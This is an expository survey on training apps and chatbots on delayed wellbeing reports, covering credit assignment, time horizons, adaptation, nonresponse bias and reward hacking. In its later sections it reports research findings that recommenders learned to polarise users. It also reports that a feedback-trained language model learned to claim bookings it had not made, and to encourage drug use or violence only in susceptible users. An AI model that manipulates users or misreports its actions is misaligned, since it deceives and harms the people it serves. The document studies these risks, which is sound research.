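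An error as large as the one in the hard-spell example would be obvious with 1,000 users in each group. Detecting an error of 0.1 points, half the size of the day-10 effect, would take at least 25,000 in each. If the estimates agreed for many different suggestions, the developer would have good reason to trust that log, at least while users and the way of choosing suggestions stayed much the same. If they disagreed, the log would be missing something important, whichever algorithm was used to analyze it.

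The Pandora advertising experiment described earlier made a similar comparison, and several standard methods failed it. These methods could easily do worse on wellbeing logs, because people's troubles affect both how they use an app and how they answer its questions. A service that wants to keep relying on its counsellor's judgement could still choose suggestions at random for one user in ten. Measuring the effect of one known suggestion would then take about 31,000 users instead of 3,100, but the result would not depend on assumptions about what the counsellor knew.

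## Hidden circumstances, adaptation and the choice of time horizon

Sending suggestions at random keeps unrecorded troubles from biasing the estimate of a suggestion's average effect, but a program that learns step by step must also describe each user with a state. Researchers disagree about whether recorded data can supply that state. The methods that work in games should carry over to wellbeing if sleep, mood and past suggestions capture what matters about a person. But if these data leave out too much, or if the person changes before she answers the survey, some of those methods will give day 10 the wrong credit no matter how many people use the app.

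### The Markov assumption

Under the Markov assumption, the current state and action contain everything about the past that helps to predict what happens next. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, define it in roughly this way:

$$P(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t, \text{all earlier history}) = P(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t).$$

If this holds, some policy based only on the current state does as well as any policy based on the whole history. Otherwise, the best action today may depend on something that happened weeks ago.

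Bootstrapping relies most on the assumption that each state is complete, because it replaces the rest of the trajectory with the predicted value of the next state. Monte Carlo relies on it least, because it waits for the report itself. RUDDER's LSTM and synthetic returns can use the whole record, so they don't need each state to be complete. The surrogate index relies on a similar assumption, called surrogacy.

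In Harutyunyan and colleagues' Delayed Effect problem, the situations that follow the first choice look the same to the program until the end (aliasing). TD learning averages over them, so it gives both first actions the same value.

The same thing happens in the earlier example where the app's state contains only the day number and today's mood. All users look alike from day 11 on, so one-step TD learning finds no difference between sending and withholding. Eligibility traces recover a fraction $\lambda^{80}$ of the true difference of 0.2 points, which is 0.09 points with $\lambda = 0.99$ and 0.00004 with $\lambda = 0.9$. With a complete state, $\lambda$ would only affect how TD learning reaches the correct value, but here it changes the value reached, and more reports would not help.

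### What memory can restore

A developer can fix this example by adding the day-10 suggestion to the state. In general, though, nobody knows how far back the state has to reach. Shi and colleagues developed a test for this. One model uses the current state to predict the next state, and another uses it to predict the previous one. If the Markov assumption holds, the two models' errors are unrelated. If the test rejects the assumption, the researchers add another past step to the state and repeat the test.

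They applied the test to eight weeks of hourly data from six people with type 1 diabetes, including blood sugar, meals, exercise and insulin. It rejected states covering one, two and three hours, but not four (p = 0.068, with a threshold of 0.01). When they learned insulin policies from three patients and evaluated them on the other three, the four-hour state had the best estimated value, −52.6, compared with −90.8 for one hour. The estimates are noisy, since three hours did worse than two, and eight hours did almost as well as four. The failure to reject the four-hour state also doesn't prove that four hours of history is enough, especially with only six patients.

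Sometimes no fixed number of past measurements is enough. In the tiger problem, a standard test that Shi and colleagues also used, a tiger sits behind one of two doors. Each time the program listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.7. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. After one listen, opening the door that seems safer scores −23 on average. After three listens that agree, the program can be 93% sure which door is safe, and the average score rises to about +2. Each earlier listen adds information, so a state that leaves any out is incomplete.

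Memory helps in the tiger problem because each listen gives new, independent evidence about where the tiger is. If a user always rates her day as 7, whatever happened, 30 ratings are no more informative than one. A recurrent network or a transformer can find signs of hidden circumstances in a long record, but only if those circumstances affected what was recorded.

### Hidden states in a simulated health app

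In *Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability*, Karine, Klasnja and colleagues (2023) measured how much hidden circumstances reduced the performance of a simulated app that encourages walking. At each of up to 50 decision points, the app could send nothing, a general message, or a message tailored to a stressed or an unstressed user. A general message added up to 50 steps to the user's step count, and a correctly tailored one added up to 200. Messages lost some of their effect as the user got used to them (habituation). Each wrongly tailored message raised the user's risk of disengagement by 0.4, and when the risk reached 1, the user stopped using the app permanently.

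The researchers compared REINFORCE, which uses complete returns, with a version of DQN, which bootstraps, and first tested both with a less accurate stress sensor. When the sensor was wrong about 40% of the time and the program received only its best guess, both methods lost about half their reward. Giving the program the probability of stress instead helped at lower error rates. At a 17% error rate, it added 763 steps per episode for DQN and 515 for REINFORCE, which sent fewer tailored messages when stress was uncertain. At 41%, the improvement was no longer significant.

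They then hid habituation and disengagement risk. Even when stress was known perfectly, DQN's average total fell from about 3,000 steps to about 1,500, while REINFORCE's fell only a little. With 10% sensor errors and access to the probabilities, REINFORCE beat DQN by 1,367 steps.

This result supports the view that a poor state harms bootstrapping most, but it comes from a simulation with three runs per setting. REINFORCE also trained on 15,000 episodes, while DQN trained on 1,000. DQN's learning had apparently levelled off, so more training might not have closed the gap, but an app with 1,000 users could not supply 15,000 episodes to either method. Rewards arrived after every step, which makes the task much easier than learning from one report on day 90.

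Karine and colleagues suggest that memory might help DQN, but they didn't test this. In their simulation, habituation depends only on when the app sent messages, so a program that remembered its messages could calculate it exactly. Stress is drawn at random at each step, independently of earlier steps, so remembering earlier sensor readings would not help. Real stress usually lasts longer than one step, which makes memory more useful for real people.

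### How quickly people adapt

Even a complete record leaves open when to measure the outcome, because wellbeing tends to drift back after a change. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, describe a model by Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein in which people compare their circumstances $X$ with a standard $L$ that follows those circumstances:

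$$L_t = \kappa X_{t-1} + (1-\kappa)L_{t-1}.$$

If someone's circumstances improve and stay better, the gap between $X$ and $L$ shrinks by a fraction $\kappa$ at each step. With a daily $\kappa$ of about 0.09, the gap halves every week. In the model, some experiences can also feel good or bad whatever the person is used to, so adaptation need not be complete.

The best-known early evidence on adaptation is weak. It comes from a 1978 study that compared 22 lottery winners and 29 paralysed accident victims with 22 other people. The accident victims were less happy than the comparison group by 0.75 standard deviations, and nobody had measured the participants' happiness before the wins or accidents, yet many readers concluded that people adapt to almost anything.

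Studies that follow the same people for years are more informative. *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues) followed over 24,000 people for 15 years. On average, their life satisfaction moved back towards its earlier level after a change in marital status, but individuals differed substantially. Unemployment is the clearest exception to this pattern. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) found little evidence that German men adapt to it, and *Does it Really Feel the Same?* (Luhmann and Eid, 2009) found that life satisfaction generally falls further with repeated unemployment. Luhmann and Intelisano report that about 20% of people in long-running studies had significant and lasting changes in life satisfaction.

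Following an app's suggestion usually changes a person's life much less than a marriage or a job loss does, so its effect may fade at a different rate. The closest evidence comes from exercises designed to raise happiness. *Will Happiness-Trainings Make Us Happier?* cites a meta-analysis in which their effect on wellbeing fell from 0.34 standard deviations to 0.22 at follow-up, and a later reanalysis that put the effect at only about 0.1. *Moderators of wellbeing interventions* notes that people may adapt more when the activities are similar from week to week, so an app's repeated suggestions to call a friend may become less effective.

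### A final score or a running total

Suppose a suggestion on day 10 raises someone's wellbeing by 0.5 points, and the gain halves every week. By day 90 only about 0.0002 points remain, so a trial based on the final report would need about two billion people in each group to detect the effect. But the gain adds up to about 5 point-days over the period, the equivalent of feeling one point better for five days. The table compares this suggestion with two others that the app might send on day 10:

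| Suggestion | Effect on wellbeing | First week, point-days | First 30 days, point-days | All 80 days, point-days | Day-90 report, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a weekend trip | +0.5, halving every week | +2.5 | +4.8 | +5 | +0.0002 |
| Apply for a new job | None for 70 days, then +0.2 | 0 | 0 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Start running | −0.3 for 30 days, then +0.3 | −2.1 | −9 | +6 | +0.3 |

The job application ranks higher than the trip on the final report but lower on the running total. Both rankings can be correct, because the final report and the running total measure different outcomes.

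Running is best on both measures, but an app that learned from a 7-day or 30-day window would avoid it, unless it added a good forecast of later wellbeing to each window's total. Discounting can cause the same mistake. A discount factor of 0.98 per day lowers the 80-day total for running from +6 to about −1.6.

An app trained on the final report would also learn to save pleasant suggestions for the days just before the survey, because a trip on day 89 would still add 0.45 points on day 90. A running total removes this incentive but requires frequent reports.

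A trial with a long window also needs more users when effects fade. Suppose people's average wellbeing varies between them with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, whether it is averaged over one week or 80 days. The trip raises the average by 0.36 points in the first week, which a trial could detect with about 270 people per group. Over 80 days the average gain is only 0.06 points, and the trial would need about 8,900 per group. This is a reason to use short horizons, but only for suggestions whose benefits come early.

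### Habits and depletion

Effects can also build up over many actions. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, model a recommender system in which use becomes a habit but also drains the user's interest. With $u$ for the rate of use and $z$ for interest, between 0 and 1, the model is

$$u_i = u_{i-1}(1 - a + b_i z_i), \qquad z_i = z_{i-1}\big(1 + c(1 - z_{i-1}) - d\,u_{i-1}\big).$$

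Good recommendations (a large $b_i$) increase use while interest is high, but heavy use lowers interest. A break temporarily sets $b_i$ and $d$ to zero, so use falls while interest recovers. In a continuous version with a constant $b$, long-run use is highest when the system suggests a break at a share $1 - 2a/b$ of visits, or never if that is negative. If $b$ is four times $a$, suggesting a break at half of visits raises long-run use by a third compared with never suggesting one.

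Use of the service falls only some time after people lose interest, so a method that credits recent actions would attribute the drop to the last few recommendations, even though interest began to decline much earlier. Interest is also hidden, so TD learning based only on the rate of use would give the same value to two people who use the service equally often, even if one is becoming more interested and the other is about to lose interest.

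In tests based on a million film ratings, Saig and Rosenfeld's method increased long-term use by 6.0% over a system without breaks, and came within 1% of a policy that was given the true model. A rule that imposed breaks above a fixed level of use gained 5.7%, but only with the best level, chosen in hindsight, and a slightly lower level did harm. The ratings were real, but the researchers simulated how often people returned, using the equations above. They also measured use of the service rather than wellbeing, assuming that the two go together in the long run.

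### People who leave and people who change

A person who stops using the app may never answer the survey. In Karine and colleagues' simulation, leaving ends the episode, so the program loses all later rewards. That makes sense when the rewards are steps that the app prompts, but a person's wellbeing continues after they delete a wellbeing app, and they may even be doing well.

Suppose a suggestion has no effect on wellbeing but annoys some people into leaving. With or without the suggestion, half of the users would report 5 out of 10 on day 90 and half would report 7, for an average of 6. But a fifth of the less satisfied recipients leave before then. The remaining recipients average 6.11, so the suggestion seems to add 0.11 points. If the program counts missing reports as zero, the average is 5.5 and the suggestion seems to do serious harm. Without further information, the missing tenth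 of recipients could have reported anything from 0 to 10, so the effect could be anywhere from −0.5 to +0.5. Reaching a random sample of the people who left would narrow this range far more than recruiting new users.

People who stay in a study also change over time. Luhmann and Intelisano report that the correlation between people's earlier and later wellbeing scores falls over the years to about 0.30. A starting score then explains only 9% of the variance in the later score, so it is a poor baseline for a very long study.

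What people mean by a score may also change. Suppose a suggestion leads someone to have dinner with friends every week, and her life satisfaction rises from 7 to 8 and then returns to 7. She may enjoy the dinners less than she used to, or she may enjoy them just as much but expect more from life. Both explanations fit the same scores. Researchers can partly separate them by asking her to rate the same descriptions of fictional lives at each survey. If those ratings also fall, her standard has probably risen.

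The app's policy may change too. A developer who updates it every week will have changed it 11 times between day 10 and the survey. The final report then reflects a mixture of old policies, and credit learned under them may be wrong for the new one, as in the choir example. Short horizons also have the advantage of reducing this problem, because feedback arrives sooner. Shi and colleagues' test assumes a fixed policy, so a developer could not apply it unchanged to logs from an app that keeps learning.

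### Data that would decide between horizons

To choose a horizon, a developer needs to know how a suggestion's effect changes over time. A trial could send one suggestion to a random half of 20,000 users, then ask each user about her wellbeing once, in a randomly chosen week of the following 12. If everyone answered, the average effect over the first four weeks would have a standard error of about 0.05 points, and the average over the last eight about 0.035. The trial would clearly show that running lowers wellbeing at first and raises it later. It would be less conclusive about the weekend trip, whose total effect of 5 point-days would have a standard error of about 2.4.

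The survey should ask about both mood and life satisfaction. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined 313 samples totalling 65,911 people and found that most life events had stronger and more consistent effects on people's judgements of their lives than on their feelings. If a running total of mood disagreed with a final life-satisfaction report, the disagreement could therefore come from the questions asked rather than the time horizon.

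The trial could also test whether the state leaves out anything relevant. Among users whose records look the same on day 30, those who received the suggestion on day 10 should report the same later wellbeing as those who did not. If they don't, the state is incomplete, and bootstrapping from it would lose part of the suggestion's credit. If several suggestions had the same ranking at every horizon, the developer could safely use the shortest horizon. If the rankings differed, as they do for the trip and the job application, more data would make the estimate of each effect more precise, but the developer would still have to choose between a better final report and better wellbeing over the 80 days.

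## Whether a wellbeing score is a fit target for training

Whatever horizon researchers choose, they assume that a higher wellbeing score means a better life. A weak link between the two does limited damage while researchers only read the scores, but it can do much more once a program is rewarded for raising them. Supporters of training on long-term wellbeing think that even a rough measure of how people fare later would be a better target than what most chatbots optimise now. Critics reply that a program can raise a score without helping anyone, and that better credit assignment makes the program more likely to learn to do this.

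### The case for an opt-in wellbeing mode

Developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences between responses. Anderson and colleagues think this works well for code and summaries, which a rater can judge immediately, but rewards agreement when someone wants advice about their life. They describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. It is reasonable to tell her once that the other person is probably just busy, but repeating this for several weeks can delay an honest look at the relationship. Raters who judge each reply separately don't penalise the repetition.

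One proposal is for providers to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that developers optimise and evaluate for delayed outcomes, such as less regret. Users could choose a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. Ordinary preference training could remain the default.

Of the training signals Anderson and colleagues suggest, the one that takes the fewest resources is a score for features of single replies that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to see another person's perspective. A model that predicts how a conversation will turn out from its first part, much as TD learning and return decomposition do, takes more. Comparing whole conversations by their later results takes the most. It avoids dividing credit among replies but requires follow-up. Anderson and colleagues accept that somebody still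 has to specify the goal, whichever signal is used.

Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google make a similar case in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026). They use "alignment myopia" to mean a focus on immediate preferences that neglects later consequences. They divide wellbeing into cognitive capacity, social health, emotional wellbeing, and identity and agency, and argue that AI can help each at first but harm it with repeated use. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI made the specialists more productive early on while their expertise gradually eroded.

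That example supports a longer horizon, but it also counts against using a single score, since a doctor could lose expertise without reporting lower life satisfaction. Recommender systems are another warning. According to Denton and colleagues, platforms that moved from clicks to "long-term value" mostly measured it by whether users kept coming back, so they lengthened the horizon without measuring wellbeing.

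### How a program can raise a score without helping

A recommendation affects what a user clicks now, and it may also change her opinions, which affect what she clicks later. A program rewarded for later clicks can therefore gain by changing her opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) call this user tampering in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. In their definition, a program exploits tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on opinions.

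To test whether this happens, they simulated a program that recommends 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five users ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. When the program showed a partisan user an article from the opposing side, she became more likely to click on articles from her own side, up to a probability of 0.75. A Q-learning program learned to spend roughly the first quarter of an episode finding out which side a user was on. It then showed her mostly articles from the opposing side until halfway through, and articles from her own side after that. It did not do this to the centrist, because it could not polarise that user.

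Giving credit for distant clicks can lead the program to polarise a user. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Suppose each right-wing article she is shown raises her chance of clicking on left-wing articles by 0.04. Showing her one then loses 0.3 expected clicks immediately and gains 0.04 on every later left-wing article, so the gain exceeds the loss after eight of them. With a discount factor of 0.8, the discounted gain is at most 0.16 clicks, so the program would leave her opinions alone. With a factor of 0.95 and 29 recommendations to go, the discounted gain is about 0.59 clicks, and the program would polarise her.

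The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can learn to tamper, but not how often real systems do. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into a very simple environment, which they say tells us little about how tampering would look in practice. They also found that a crude policy earned similar rewards by recommending ten articles at random and then sticking with the most successful source. Tampering was therefore not necessary for good results, yet the program learned to tamper every time they retrained it.

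A wellbeing app could similarly raise its survey scores without any lasting benefit to users. Suppose it reminded users of people who are worse off just before the survey, and this raised the average report by 0.5 points for an hour. Randomising the reminder would not expose the problem, because the reminder does cause higher reports. Detecting this effect would take about 500 users, compared with 3,100 for the useful day-10 suggestion, so an app with 1,000 users would probably learn to send the reminder and miss the suggestion.

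Lowering someone's expectations is harder to classify. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse later requests for junk food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied, so her report is honest, but this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

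### Why short horizons are not safe either

Even if long-range credit helps programs find these routes, keeping the horizon short may not prevent manipulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that manipulation also emerges when the feedback comes within a conversation. They trained a small language model that had already had safety training to win approval from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that it had made the booking or to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage violence or drug use in users who rewarded encouragement.

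Even when only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy setting were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else. Adding safety data to the training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The experiments show that an approval signal can reward harmful behaviour within one or two exchanges, which weakens the case for keeping it as the only target. However, language models played the users, as they did in MICA, so the experiments don't show how often real people would reward such behaviour.

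Carroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. Under weak conditions, rewarding people's satisfaction over a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to influence them, while a shorter horizon can create other incentives. Judging everything by a person's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem, because a therapy chatbot might then reinforce unhealthy patterns of thought that its user would otherwise have come to question. They compared eight objectives and found that each either led to undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the best policy.

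*MONA* (2025) trains a program to maximise only the reward for its next action, and bases that reward on an overseer's judgement of how the action will turn out. Later outcomes never feed back into training, so the program cannot learn a manipulative plan from its eventual success. It also cannot discover that the day-10 suggestion works, so the overseer would have to know that already.

### People who don't answer

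A score can also rise because different people answer the survey. For example, a useless suggestion can annoy some unhappy users into leaving, so their low ratings are no longer counted. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, studied a large recommender system at Google where users answered about 2% of satisfaction surveys. Items with higher ratings also had higher response rates.

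Suppose the wellbeing app surveys 10,000 users. Half would report a score of 8, and 3% of them respond, while the other half would report 5, and 1% of them respond. The true mean is 6.5, but the app receives 150 reports of 8 and 50 reports of 5, which average 7.25.

Christakopoulou and colleagues correct for this with inverse-probability weighting, using the chance that a user answers instead of the chance that she receives a message. They train one network with two outputs. One predicts the rating $\hat{s}$, and the other predicts the probability $P(r = 1 \mid x)$ that a user will respond, given what the system has recorded about her, the item and the situation ($x$). The network learns the ratings by minimising

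$$L = \sum_{\text{responses}} \frac{1}{P(r = 1 \mid x)}\,\ell(s, \hat{s}),$$

where $s$ is the actual rating and $\ell$ measures the error in the prediction. In the app, each report of 8 would get a weight of 33 and each report of 5 a weight of 100, which restores the mean of 6.5.

To reduce the noise from large weights, the researchers limited them to a middle range, which introduced some bias. If the app kept its weights between 40 and 67, for instance, it would estimate a mean of 6.9. In their tests, weighting reduced prediction errors for users who were unlikely to respond, without making predictions worse for the others. In a live experiment, it reduced dissatisfying experiences overall, though they rose slightly among the users who answered most often.

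These results are encouraging, but the correction depends on what the system has recorded. If nothing in the app's records distinguished contented users from the rest, everyone would appear to have a response rate of 2%. All the weights would then be 50, and the estimated mean would remain 7.25. Training adds another difficulty because the policy can change who responds. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) treats this as a missing-data problem in each group in experiments. An app that keeps learning would have to re-estimate its response rates whenever its policy changed.

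### Rewards and values

Even complete and honest reports might not reveal what people value. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An app that optimised his life satisfaction would steer him away from poetry.

Some proposals look beneath people's reports to the rewards that drive human learning. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, defines a person's reward function as her innate disposition to treat things as valuable when she learns what to value. Food and some social contact are rewarding in this sense, while people have to learn to value books and particular friends. An AI system that inferred this function would know a person's most fundamental values, but Butlin gives three reasons to doubt that it should aim to satisfy them:

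- In standard reinforcement learning, reward comes from outside the agent, but the brain generates its own reward signals. If the learning agent is only a part of the mind that receives those signals, brain stimulation could produce a highly rewarding life.
- Nobody is sure how pleasure relates to reward. If they are the same thing, a life of pleasant simulated experiences would score very well, although many philosophers think it would not be a good life.
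- People seem to learn values through several systems, which may have different reward functions. Reinforcement learning may even be the wrong model of how people learn and choose, in which case they may have no reward function at all.

Butlin also sees grounds for optimism. If the rewards of company depend on real friends and family, a highly rewarding life would include good relationships, plenty of food and little physical suffering. It could also include knowledge and achievement, since people seem to find progress in learning rewarding.

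These doubts apply more to momentary mood than to life satisfaction, which is a person's judgment of her own life. Someone could enjoy a simulated life and still judge it a poor one if she knew it was simulated. But the argument weakens the idea that an app could work out what a person values just by finding the experiences that make her feel good.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that people also care about many things they never get to act on. Most people would hate to find a scorpion in their bedroom, but an app could never learn this from their records if it had never happened. We can predict it because we know that people value their health. De Font-Reaulx concludes that an AI system must infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. He calculates the total value of an outcome $o$ as

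$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i),$$

where $r(o)$ is its value for its own sake and each impact is the difference it makes to the expected value of another outcome $x_i$.

Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −10 and avoiding it at 0, and believes that a vaccination lowers her risk from 20% to 5%. If she doesn't care about the vaccination for its own sake, its value to her is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. If she learned that she was immune, the value would fall to zero. A program couldn't predict this if its only data were the value of 1.5, because that number doesn't include her reason for wanting the vaccination.

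Credit assignment is similarly limited because it estimates how much an action changed the score without separating what a person wants for its own sake from what she wants as a means to something else. De Font-Reaulx's proposal would add that information, though it is a theory with simple examples, not a tested system. He also leaves open what to do when a person's values rest on false beliefs, as when a smoker thinks smoking is harmless.

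### Evaluation, constraints and consent

A developer could measure wellbeing without training on it. Anderson and colleagues suggest using opt-in follow-ups, days or weeks later, first for evaluation and then for training where researchers have validated them. Evaluation is easier than training because comparing two versions of a chatbot doesn't require dividing credit among thousands of replies.

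But repeated evaluation can become a slow form of training. If a developer tested 20 equally good versions on 1,000 users each and kept the one with the highest mean report, that version would score about 0.12 points above average by luck. Retesting it on new users would correct for the luck, but wouldn't detect a version that had won by changing how people answer.

Another option is to use the score as a constraint. The program would maximise helpfulness $H$ while keeping mean wellbeing $W$ close to its level under the existing policy $\pi_0$:

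$$\max_\pi E_\pi[H] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\pi[W] \ge E_{\pi_0}[W] - \varepsilon.$$

A program that already met this condition would gain nothing by raising the score further, which removes much of the incentive to tamper. The incentive returns if the most helpful policy would break the constraint, because the program could then satisfy it by distorting the reports. Checking the constraint also takes a lot of data. A developer would need about 4,900 users in each group to show that a new policy lowers reports by less than 0.1 points. Anderson and colleagues prefer to train on several objectives and set explicit limits on failures such as manipulation and unjustified agreement, which a developer can look for in the conversations.

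Consent addresses a different objection, that a wellbeing mode would impose somebody else's idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues propose that users choose the mode, see brief reasons when the model disagrees with them, and remain free to overrule it or leave. These safeguards protect users well against open pressure, but less well against influence they don't notice. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people, and want providers to audit them. Letting Alice overrule the model also wouldn't settle her case, since both her original instruction and her later request for junk food are her own choices.

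Critics of the proposal also worry that follow-up surveys would be too noisy and would invite surveillance. Anderson and colleagues reply that developers already optimise for engagement, which can affect people's lives without anyone checking. That is a strong argument for measuring wellbeing, but it doesn't show that the measurements are good enough to train on. Trials of AI advice have found small or undetectable effects, which suggests that a training signal would be weak even if people answered honestly.

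### What developers say they do

In public statements, developers describe something closer to evaluating long-term wellbeing than to training on it. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company cares more about whether users accomplish what they came for than about time spent or clicks. OpenAI also said it had withdrawn an update that made the model too agreeable, had changed how it uses feedback, and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. It introduced reminders to take breaks and said ChatGPT should help people think through personal decisions instead of deciding for them.

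In the same statement, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Denton and colleagues criticise this kind of retention measure in recommender systems, since people may also return out of dependence. The statement doesn't mention training on users' later reports of their wellbeing. OpenAI has studied such outcomes with MIT Media Lab, and *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* presents that work as research into how chatbots affect people.

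The Google recommender that Christakopoulou and colleagues describe went further by using predicted survey answers, together with predicted engagement, to rank what users saw. The surveys covered only short-term satisfaction.

### Evidence that would change minds

The most useful experiment would randomly assign volunteers to a chatbot's default mode or to a mode trained on delayed wellbeing reports. Researchers would compare the groups on measures not used in training, such as reports from a close friend and progress on goals each volunteer wrote down beforehand. They would also follow up with a random sample of the people who didn't answer. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations on one of these measures would take about 1,570 people in each group, as with the day-10 suggestion.

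If the trained mode improved other measures as well as the score it was trained to raise, critics would have much less reason to think that it had merely changed people's answers. If only that score improved, even supporters should suspect that it had. The researchers could also tell each volunteer what the mode did and how her life changed, ask whether she approves, and compare her answer with what she said she wanted at the start. If she approves and the changes match what she wanted, that would be better evidence that the mode served her values than a higher score alone.

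A second test would give the program a way to raise the scores without improving wellbeing. Developers could let it send the reminder about people who are worse off to volunteers who have consented to a study that includes misleading messages, and not list the reminder as a forbidden action. If the program used the reminder more often as training continued, despite the developers' general safeguards, they should use wellbeing scores only for evaluation. If it repeatedly did not use several such shortcuts while still learning which suggestions help, the case for training on the scores would be much stronger.
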